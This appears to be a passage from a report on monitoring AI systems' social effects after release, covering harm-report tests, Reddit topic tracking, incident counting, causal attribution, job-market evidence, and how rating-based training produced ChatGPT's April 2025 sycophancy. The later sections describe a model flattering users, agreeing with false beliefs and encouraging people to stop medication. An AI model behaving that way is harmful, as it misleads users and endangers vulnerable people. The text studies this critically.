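To see how quickly such a test might work, Dai and colleagues replayed real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, and the test compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only until 80 reports, on 5 April.

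Later medical studies confirmed that young men were most affected, and Dai and colleagues think their test might have found this with less data. But they had already picked out myocarditis from all possible side effects. Doctors first drew attention to it in 2021 by describing individual cases. The test could have shown who was at risk only after someone suspected the condition.

The mortgage example uses real decisions from 2019 on about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders. Dai and colleagues divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and counted a rejection as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Since nobody had collected reports of harm, they simulated them under three assumptions about who reports. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the betting test, along with the true relative risk of the first group the test flagged.

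| Who reports | Reports before alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rejected applicants with low debts | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly rejected applicants with high debts | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with a real excess of harm even when most reports came from people whom a lender had some reason to reject. With a stricter β, it identified groups with more harm but needed many times more reports. In one of the 100 runs behind the 16,425 figure, it had still not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it.

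A faster test can flag the wrong groups when the reports are misleading. With β = 1.6 and reports mostly from applicants with high debts, a simpler test based on a large-sample approximation raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, or almost no excess. They were overrepresented among the reports, but not because lenders had wrongly rejected them more often.

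### Whether anyone could have noticed emotional use sooner

Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly because the replies were funny, alarming and easy to share. A slow change in why people use a chatbot attracts less attention. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether anyone could have noticed, in near real time, that people were turning to ChatGPT for emotional support.

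Researchers collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. Software turned each post into an embedding. A sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to describe data with a few items from a list, then sorted the posts by topic, without anyone specifying therapy as a topic in advance. A language model named each topic.

Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 per cent of the total in January 2023 to 3 per cent in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6 to 3.8 per cent by April 2025. The best-fitting start date for both rises was 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

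That analysis used all three years of posts, which nobody had in 2024. The researchers therefore also designed a monitoring method called PuLSE and ran it through the posts in order:

1. It learns a list of 64 topics from the first 16 weeks of posts.
2. As new posts arrive, it checks how well the list still describes them. If the error grows too large, it builds a new list from all the posts so far.
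3. A person chooses topics to watch, and a sequential test raises an alarm when posts on a topic become at least 5 per cent more frequent than before.

The method rebuilt its list only three times. It first flagged therapy on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after GPT-4o's release and six months before OpenAI withdrew the update that had made the model more flattering.

This is the best evidence so far that public posts can reveal an unplanned social effect early, but the researchers ran the method in hindsight and picked the therapy topics by hand, knowing what they would find. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alarm at about the same time, and it's unclear whether anyone in 2024 would have treated gratitude as a warning. The first topic list, from March 2023, already included therapy, but the description of therapy was too poor to trigger an alarm. PuLSE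 can therefore detect that a topic is growing, but a person still has to judge which growing topics matter.

More posts don't necessarily mean more use, either. People post about what seems new or stirs their feelings, so posts about programming declined even as ChatGPT became part of everyday work. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, whiter and better educated than the general population. The alarm doesn't distinguish harm from benefit, and about a fifth of the posts about therapy also described ChatGPT's positive impact. Dai and colleagues do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

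OpenAI had also considered the risk before October 2024. Its safety report on GPT-4o, published that August, included a section on emotional reliance. The alarm could have added evidence that emotional use was growing among ordinary users.

The study also gives a reason not to judge an effect by its share of traffic. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Yet in the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 406 of the 1,332 posts complaining about the change (30.5 per cent) involved emotional engagement. These percentages measure different things, and people who feel attached to a model are more likely to complain when it disappears. That tendency is informative, though, because a count of messages gives a conversation with a companion the same weight as a request for a recipe.

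### Asking a model the same questions every week

Researchers can still read Reddit posts years later, but they usually have no way to recover a chatbot's past answers. A voter who asks whether she can vote in her state's primary may get a different answer today than she would have last month. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, therefore propose longitudinal monitoring, in which a research group would ask many models questions on a wide range of topics, daily or weekly, and keep every answer.

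This could mean asking the city's benefits adviser the same 50 questions every Monday, including one from a 74-year-old widow about her heating allowance. The record would show the week when the reply to her question went from eleven documents to two, revealing a change the supplier had made without telling anyone. Researchers would then have the dates they need to study whether the answers affected claims.

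Each question needs to be asked many times, because a model can answer it differently each time. Suppose a model's error rate on a question about voting rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Ten attempts would produce about one error before the change and two after it, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. With 200 attempts, there would be about 20 errors before and 40 after. But asking each of five models 100 questions, 200 times per question, would produce 100,000 answers to collect and check every week. Metaxa and Engler accept that their proposal is costly, especially across many countries and languages.

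Fixed questions are also a poor way to discover new uses. A list written in 2023 probably wouldn't include a user asking whether the chatbot she has named will miss her. Analysts could find such questions in conversations or forum posts and add them to the list, but they would have no record of how earlier models answered them. It therefore makes sense to start with more questions than anyone currently needs.

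### Counting incidents

Incident databases collect harmful events involving many different AI systems, mostly from news reports. By October 2025 one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, held about 1,200 incidents. They can alert a developer to a failure that another company has already experienced, but they are easy to misread as a measure of risk. In simplified form,

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents that someone records

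Suppose a database records 20 cases of a certain fraud one year and 60 the next. If use of the technology has doubled and the share of cases journalists cover has grown by half, those two changes would explain the tripling even if the risk per use stayed the same.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow a remedy from epidemiology. Health agencies rarely know exactly how many people have a disease, but they can often tell whether it is spreading or settling down. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for a type of AI incident:

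1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which doesn't prove that there are none.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: cases increase faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but they are less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep cases infrequent and mild.

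A type of incident can also move backwards, for example if a safeguard stops working.

To estimate the phase, Abraham and colleagues correct the counts for reporting delays, divide by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. Use is easier to measure for driverless cars, because California publishes the miles they drive. Even so, the database held only 75 incidents over more than ten years, and entries appeared an average of 170 days after the event. Nobody knows how much use there is of deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). Abraham and colleagues estimate it from how many programmers have bookmarked the main deepfake tools on a software-sharing site, halving the weight of each bookmark every two years. This is a weak substitute, since a criminal can make thousands of fakes without bookmarking anything.

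They conclude that statistical models alone can't adequately judge the risk, and that human experts should use the models' output to decide which phase applies. People already want such judgments, sometimes too eagerly. Within days of the AI Incident Database's blog describing deepfake fraud as a default business model, the *Guardian* called the post a "study" and reported that it had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

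The phases work best for harms that somebody has already named and that happen as separate events. A gradual change, such as residents no longer expecting help from the council, is unlikely to enter an incident database.

### Surveys and social statistics

Surveys can reach people who don't use a system and wouldn't think of filing a report about it. They are also a simple way to learn how far a habit has spread. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 per cent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. They also cite a study in which 13 per cent of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 election. These two figures can't be used to measure growth, because they come from different countries, and one covers any news at any time while the other covers a single topic in a single week. To detect a trend, a survey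 has to put the same question to comparable people each time.

Surveys are also poor at detecting rare effects. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a poll of 1,000 users will include, on average, one person who was harmed. Surveys also depend on somebody thinking to ask the right question and on respondents knowing the answer, which the pupils who used GPT Base did not.

Social statistics avoid the last problem because they record what people do. Examples include exam results, benefit claims, visits to advice desks and club membership. Schools and councils often collect these for their own purposes, so the records may start before the AI system arrived, giving analysts a baseline they could not create afterwards. They also include people who have never used the system.

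Regional statistics are often slow and coarse. Suppose 5,000 people a month visit advice charities across a region, 500 of them from one city, and 200 of those 500 stop coming because of the city's AI adviser. The regional total falls by 4 per cent, which could pass for an ordinary bad month. If the charities also record which town each visitor comes from, they will see a fall of 40 per cent in visitors from the city. Somebody would still have to establish whether the adviser was responsible, but a fall that large would give them a reason to investigate.

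## Establishing whether the AI system caused the change

Advice charities in the city with the online benefits adviser have lost 200 of their 500 monthly visitors. Attribution means establishing how much of that fall the adviser caused. It requires comparing the actual number of visitors with the number there would have been without the adviser, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers need a substitute for it.

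Comparing visitor numbers before and after the launch shows the AI adviser's effect only if nothing else changed. Suppose a neighbouring town of the same size has no adviser, and visitors to its charities fell from 500 to 440, perhaps because the government simplified a form. If the city would have followed the same trend without the adviser, 60 of the 200 visitors it lost would have stopped coming anyway, and the adviser accounts for the other 140. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two places would otherwise have moved in parallel. Analysts can check whether they moved in parallel in earlier years, but can't prove that they would have continued to.

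The comparison with the town becomes misleading once people there widely use AI too. Suppose another 100 people a month in the town start asking ChatGPT about benefits instead of visiting a charity. The town's charities are now down 160 visits, and the same calculation gives only 40 lost visits as the effect of the city's adviser. That could be the right estimate for the adviser alone, because without it the city's residents might have gone to ChatGPT too, but it is far too low as an estimate of how AI in general has affected the charities. Before calculating an effect, evaluators therefore have to specify whether they are comparing the city with how it would be without the council's adviser or without any chatbots.

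When a chatbot has more than a billion users, there are hardly any towns without users to compare against. Individuals who don't use it are still easy to find, but they may differ from users in age, job or curiosity, and they live among people who do use it.

### Why an A/B test misses social effects

Software companies usually control for such differences with an A/B test. They give a new feature to some users at random, leave the rest with the old version and compare the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the feature should explain any difference larger than chance would produce. This works well for testing whether a shorter reply leads more people to finish a form. But it assumes that giving the feature to one person does not affect anyone else, which is often false for social effects.

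Suppose people spend 30 hours a month with friends, and a new companion feature leads each user to spend 4 hours fewer. Their friends then have fewer people to meet. When half the population has the feature, this spillover reduces everyone's time with friends by 3 hours, on top of the 4 hours that users already lose. When everybody has it, the spillover is 6 hours.

| | Direct effect | Spillover | Hours with friends |
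|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the feature | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Half have it: people with it | −4 | −3 | 23 |
| Half have it: people without it | 0 | −3 | 27 |
| Everybody has it | −4 | −6 | 20 |

The A/B test compares 23 hours with 27 and shows an effect of −4 hours. Full release takes people from 30 hours to 20, an effect of −10 hours. The test underestimates the effect because the feature has already harmed people in the comparison group. A larger sample would only measure the −4 more precisely.

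Spillovers can also make a useless feature look good. A chatbot that polishes job applications may win its users more interviews in a test, because they take interviews that would have gone to other applicants. Once every applicant has it, the total number of interviews is the same as before. Audits can miss spillovers too. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, both sets of tweets came from people writing for a site that already rewarded engagement, so comparing them could not show how that reward had changed what people wrote.

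### Randomising towns, dates and offers

One remedy is to randomise whole communities. A company could switch the companion feature on for everyone in 20 towns and leave it off in 20 others. If all of a person's friends live in the same town, the averages are 20 hours with the feature and 30 without it, and the difference is the full effect of −10 hours. But if a fifth of everyone's friends live in other towns, and half of those towns have the feature, the spillover is −5.4 hours in towns with the feature and −0.6 hours in towns without it. The measured effect is then −8.8 hours, which is much closer to −10 than −4 is.

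Such a test needs far more people, because residents of the same town tend to resemble one another. To find out how many individually randomised people a sample is worth, statisticians divide its size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people measured in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns. With 1,000 people in each of 40 towns and a ρ of just 0.02, the 40,000 participants are worth about 1,900. Measuring more people in each town adds little, so the company would have to find more towns. It would also have to stop residents of the other towns from getting a similar feature from a competitor.

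A company that intends to release the feature everywhere can randomise the order instead. Suppose it divides 40 towns randomly into four groups and adds a group every three months. Researchers can then compare towns that have the feature with towns still waiting for it. Companies may find this easier to accept, because nobody goes without the feature permanently. But the last group gets it nine months after the first, which leaves no towns for comparison. The study would therefore miss an effect that takes two years to develop unless the company slowed the release, which would reduce its revenue and, if the feature is good, deprive users of benefits while they wait.

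Neither method works for a chatbot that everybody can already use. Researchers can still give randomly chosen people a reason to use it, such as a free subscription. They then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, regardless of who used the chatbot. Suppose 60 per cent of people with the offer use the chatbot, against 40 per cent of people without it, and people with the offer average 0.8 fewer hours with friends. If the offer affects time with friends only by increasing chatbot use, the extra 20 per cent who use it account for the whole difference, and they lost an average of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 hours each.

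This is called an encouragement design, and it needs a very large sample. The offer changes the behaviour of only one person in five, so detecting the effect takes about 25 times as many participants as a trial that could control who used the chatbot. The result applies only to people who use the chatbot because the subscription is free, and they may respond differently from enthusiasts. If the offers go to scattered individuals, the design measures the effect of −4 but misses the spillover, as the A/B test did. To measure both, researchers would have to make the offer to whole towns.

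### A month of ChatGPT under controlled conditions

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of how chatbot use affects people's social and emotional lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) gives the main analysis. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) combines the trial with data from ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

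The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on accounts set up for one of nine conditions. Each condition paired a version of the chatbot (text, neutral voice or more engaging voice) with a conversation type. Some participants got personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got practical ones, such as learning to budget, and the rest chose their own topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which covers compulsive or unhealthy habits.

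Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects from the conditions. An earlier version of their paper, like Phang and colleagues' summary, reported that voice users did better than text users who spent the same amount of time with the system. But participants chose to spend longer with the voice versions, so the version they were assigned may have affected their usage time. Comparing voice and text users with equal usage times is therefore no longer a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

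Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users socialised less by the end of the study and had become more dependent on the chatbot. However, the study did not assign this extra use. The main analysis allows for how each person was doing at the start, but a break-up in the second week could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

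On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare ways of using it but could not establish whether using it caused these changes. They might have come from the time of year or from taking part in a study. Three in five recruits also dropped out or failed to meet the requirements, and those who remained may have got on better with the chatbot than the others.

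The trial provides even less evidence about the effects of years of use. Most participants aimed for little more than the minimum of 140 minutes over the whole study. With about 327 people per version of the chatbot, the trial could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. It would probably have missed a harm of 0.05 standard deviations a month. That harm would reach 0.6 after a year if it kept accumulating, though it might equally fade as the novelty wore off. The researchers also didn't measure the participants' friends, so they could not have found a spillover like the one in the table.

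Logs from ordinary accounts cover more people for longer, but they lack random assignment. Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months, using software to look for signs of emotional involvement in their conversations. For most users these signs stayed level or declined, while a small group showed more of them over time. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives explained the increase. Three years of logs would not resolve this, but a long encouragement study that also surveyed participants' friends would have a better chance.

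### The missing office jobs

AI's effect on employment is hard to establish because nobody can give AI to half of an economy at random. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if earlier growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million, against 33.4 million if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the loss came mostly from employers not hiring rather than laying workers off, so layoff figures would not show it.

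The counterfactual here is a trend line, and the answer depends heavily on which years are used to draw it. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's chief economist, Gad Levanon, uses 2015 to 2019 and finds a gap twice as large as the one in the November report. Levanon seems to count a broader set of jobs, but that accounts for only part of the difference, because his gap is also larger as a share of the expected total, at about 8 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent. Small changes in the assumed growth rate add up. If 30 million jobs grow by 1.9 per cent a year instead of 1.4, there are about 1.2 million more after seven years.

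Levanon argues that if the causes were temporary, the gap from the old trend should be narrowing by now, but it is widening. That is evidence against a temporary shock. However, the gap would also widen every year if white-collar growth had slowed permanently for some reason unrelated to AI.

The main rival explanation is that companies hired too many people after the pandemic. Quartz (2026) traces the hiring boom to March 2020, when the US central bank cut its main interest rate to nearly zero. Levanon replies that the information sector, the one closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, and that banks, insurers and consultancies didn't over-hire. He also points out that employment had only just returned to its old trend by late 2022. This is a fair reply unless sustainable growth had already slowed, in which case returning to the old trend would itself have meant over-hiring.

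The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these core industries peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, so few employers could have reorganised around it by then. AI could still have deepened or prolonged the fall. Output in the same industries kept growing, which makes weak demand a poor explanation.

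Employers' explanations for job cuts don't establish whether AI caused them. When Barclays announced in October 2026 that it would cut about 5,000 roles, its chief executive described AI's part in the decision as "the icing on the cake, not the cake". Observer's *Barclays’ A.I. Bet Signals a New Era for Corporate Hiring* (2026) adds that the head of Yale's Budget Lab suspects some executives of blaming AI for cuts that owe more to tariffs or interest rates. The lab has found little evidence of disruption to US employment overall. The consultancy McKinsey cites an estimate by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work, which makes beginners harder to train, accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

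These explanations predict different patterns, so better records could help to separate them.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Firms with large debts cut hiring in all kinds of job, and resume when rates fall | Payrolls matched with company debts |
| Earlier over-hiring | Firms that grew fastest in 2021 and 2022 cut most, then stop | Each firm's payroll since 2019 |
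| Remote work | Junior hiring falls in jobs people do from home, even where AI is of little use | Payrolls by occupation and place of work |
| Moving work abroad | The same companies add similar jobs in other countries | Headcounts by company and country |
| AI | Hiring falls after a firm adopts AI, mainly for tasks it hands to AI | Payrolls matched with dates and amounts of AI use |

Several of these could be true at once. A bank might stop hiring juniors because of interest rates and then discover that AI lets it manage without them.

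Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to rule out some rival explanations. They found a 16 per cent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, which should cover most of the effect of interest rates. The result was also similar when they excluded technology firms, where over-hiring was the obvious alternative explanation, and jobs that people can do remotely. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI takes over tasks rather than helping workers with them.

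This is good evidence that AI has reduced openings for young workers in some occupations, and the November report supports this. It found that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had barely changed in the wider economy. However, multiplying the 16 per cent by the number of young workers would not give a national total of jobs lost. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 100 move from exposed to unexposed occupations. Exposed employment is now 900 and unexposed employment 1,100, a relative fall of 18 per cent, although nobody is out of work.

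Matching payrolls with firms' use of AI would improve on this, but it would bring back the problem with the A/B test. Suppose an insurer adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows from 100 staff to 105 by taking customers from a rival, which shrinks from 100 to 85. Comparing the two firms would suggest that AI had added 20 jobs, even though their combined staff fell by 10. Researchers would need to compare whole industries or regions as well as firms. The 1.5 million is an estimate of how many jobs need explaining, and researchers don't yet know how many of them AI accounts for.

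### The decline in call-centre work

Call centres allow a narrower comparison. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

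Timing alone is weak evidence, but the workforce data firm also compared call-centre employment with other office employment in middle-income countries. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Call-centre employment then stalled or fell, while other office employment kept growing. This is the same difference-in-differences reasoning used for the city and the neighbouring town. A general slump in office work is an unlikely cause, because it would have affected the other jobs too.

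Something else might still have affected only call centres. For example, customers may have switched to ordinary websites and apps, or companies may have decided to tolerate longer queues. Researchers could use companies' internal figures to distinguish between these explanations. If fewer customers ask for help, AI may have little to do with the fall. If they ask as often as before and a chatbot resolves more of their queries, AI is probably the cause, provided the company hasn't also moved staff abroad.

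Reports from the Philippines seem to contradict the global figures. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that call-centre jobs there nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025, to 2 million, and suggests that AI's efficiency is expanding demand. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, likewise found overseas employment still rising in May. Both trends could be real, since companies can cut staff in rich countries and hire some of their replacements in Manila. But most of the period from 2016 to 2025 came before ChatGPT, so the growth is weak evidence of its effect. Separate figures for each year and country would be much more useful.

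### Linking records of use to records of effects

Statistics agencies know how many people work in call centres, and AI companies know how much people use their models, but neither can see both. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments bring three kinds of record together:

- Model integration and use, mostly from the companies that host models: for example, how much each industry and region uses them.
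- Application use, mostly from the companies that build products on the models: for example, whether people use a product for screening CVs, therapy or medical questions.
- Impacts and incidents, mostly from observation: for example, reports of harm, surveys of affected people and employment statistics.

One proposal is to link regional AI use to economic outcomes. For call centres, a government could ask hosts how much each region uses their models, ask application companies how much of that use is for customer service, and match the answers with employment figures. Suppose customer-service use triples in one region over a year while call-centre jobs fall by 8 per cent, and in a similar region it hardly changes while jobs fall by 2 per cent. The difference of 6 percentage points would be an estimate of the additional AI use's effect on jobs, and it would be more convincing if the same pattern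 appeared across 50 regions.

Stein and colleagues' claim that governments could infer causal connections from such records is too optimistic if governments have only the records. A company that has already decided to shrink its call centre may buy a chatbot to cover the gap. Chatbot use and job losses would then rise together, and monthly data would show the order of these events but not the earlier decision to cut jobs.

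Stein and colleagues also suggest collecting figures on how often hosted models are unavailable, so that governments can limit the damage from failures. Researchers could use the same figures to test whether AI caused a change, because an outage cuts off everyone who relies on one host, usually for reasons unrelated to those customers. If queues at affected companies triple within an hour, their chatbots were probably doing work that the remaining staff can't absorb. But researchers couldn't tell from an outage of a few hours whether those companies would have employed more people over the past three years without the chatbots.

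These records would miss some use, because anyone can run a freely downloadable model on private hardware with no host to report it. Companies may also refuse to reveal which industries are adopting AI fastest, because that information would be useful to competitors. The proposal is a position paper with a preliminary list of data, and it doesn't test any of the links. Governments could learn much more from the records by combining them with a staggered release. If a host introduced a customer-service product region by region in random order, companies' existing plans to cut staff would no longer determine which regions got it first.

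## When the feedback signal also trains the system

Ratings, surveys and logs help people notice a social effect only while those records track it. Once a developer also trains the system to improve one of these measures, people can learn less from that measure.

Suppose residents give a thumbs-up to 80 per cent of the replies they rate from the city's AI benefits adviser. The supplier then trains the adviser to get more thumbs-ups, and the figure rises to 90 per cent. The replies may have become more useful, but the adviser may also have learned to tell residents that they probably qualify, which people like to hear whether or not it is true. Higher ratings would have been fairly good evidence of a better service before the training, but now the city has to check a measure the adviser was not trained to improve, such as the share of claims the office refuses.

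A feedback signal that also trains the system is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this about monetary policy in 1975. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, give the example of programmers who write long, repetitive code because their employer counts lines. A programmer has to notice the rule and decide to exploit it, but reinforcement learning involves no such decision because it makes any behaviour that earns a high reward more likely, including flattery.

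### How training on ratings can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can strengthen it. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare replies to the same message, a program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. In an idealised version of this training,

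chance of a reply afterwards ∝ chance beforehand × e^(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot initially agrees in 30 per cent of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. If correction scores one point more, training divides the odds by the same amount.

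| Training strength β | Agreement, if raters favour agreeing | Agreement, if raters favour correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |
| 3 | 90% | 2% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row, and only the training gets stronger. The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed with the false belief before training. If it had agreed in only one reply in 1,000, training at a strength of 2 would leave it agreeing less than 1 per cent of the time. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the chatbot's answers already varied, which probably include many requests for personal advice.

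Shapira and colleagues also show that light training can reduce sycophancy even when heavier training would increase it. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, and agreeing replies score 0 except for one in 20 that is charming enough to score 5. Agreeing replies then score lower on average, and light training (β = 0.3) reduces their share from 30 to 27 per cent. Heavier training (β = 1) raises it to 57 per cent because the charming replies become much more common. A developer who tested for sycophancy only early in training would miss this increase.

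Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding a user who suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they generated several ordinary replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The questions had known answers, so the percentage may be quite different for advice about a marriage.

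Raters may favour replies that agree with a mistaken message because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as with thumbs-up buttons.

Users may not notice that a chatbot is too agreeable. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable one, yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent said they had noticed no difference. The study was small, but the students misjudged the help they got much as the Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base did.

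### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI had combined several changes to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

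The first failure was in the feedback signal. Before a release, OpenAI runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they use ChatGPT. The test therefore partly measured what OpenAI had just trained the model to do. OpenAI then misread the good results as evidence that the update was better for users, when they showed only that users liked it.

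OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, so nobody could compare the update with that standard. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it released the update. This was a failure at the decision step, and OpenAI later said it had made the wrong call.

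Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times. They report that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version than to its rivals, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate people and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than the company suggested.

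In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks the decision reflects a habit of trusting whatever can be measured. He estimates that OpenAI was weighing hundreds of signals, most of them favourable, against a feeling that something was wrong. He rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose, and says the people who train chatbots' behaviour are not thinking about user retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that return visits had become an important measure for the product team. Both could be true, since managers could use return visits to choose between finished versions even if the trainers weren't thinking about retention.

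OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users began complaining almost at once and posted examples of absurd praise. Dai and colleagues note more frightening examples, in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

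The last step, checking whether the correction had worked, is more doubtful. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and the restored version was one of them. But it was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

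OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise to stop using user ratings in training. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and said that this use would become a bigger part of its safety work. In Argyris's terms, most of these promises are single-loop corrections, but in the last one OpenAI begins to question what the product is for.

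### The cases a rollback could not fix

Around the same time, Reddit users described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve "spiritual delusions" encouraged by ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues point out that many of these crises had been going on for weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them. Restoring an older model also doesn't undo a belief someone has built up over weeks of conversation.

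The first signs had reached OpenAI in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked staff to look into it. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress, so OpenAI had no count to compare the emails with.

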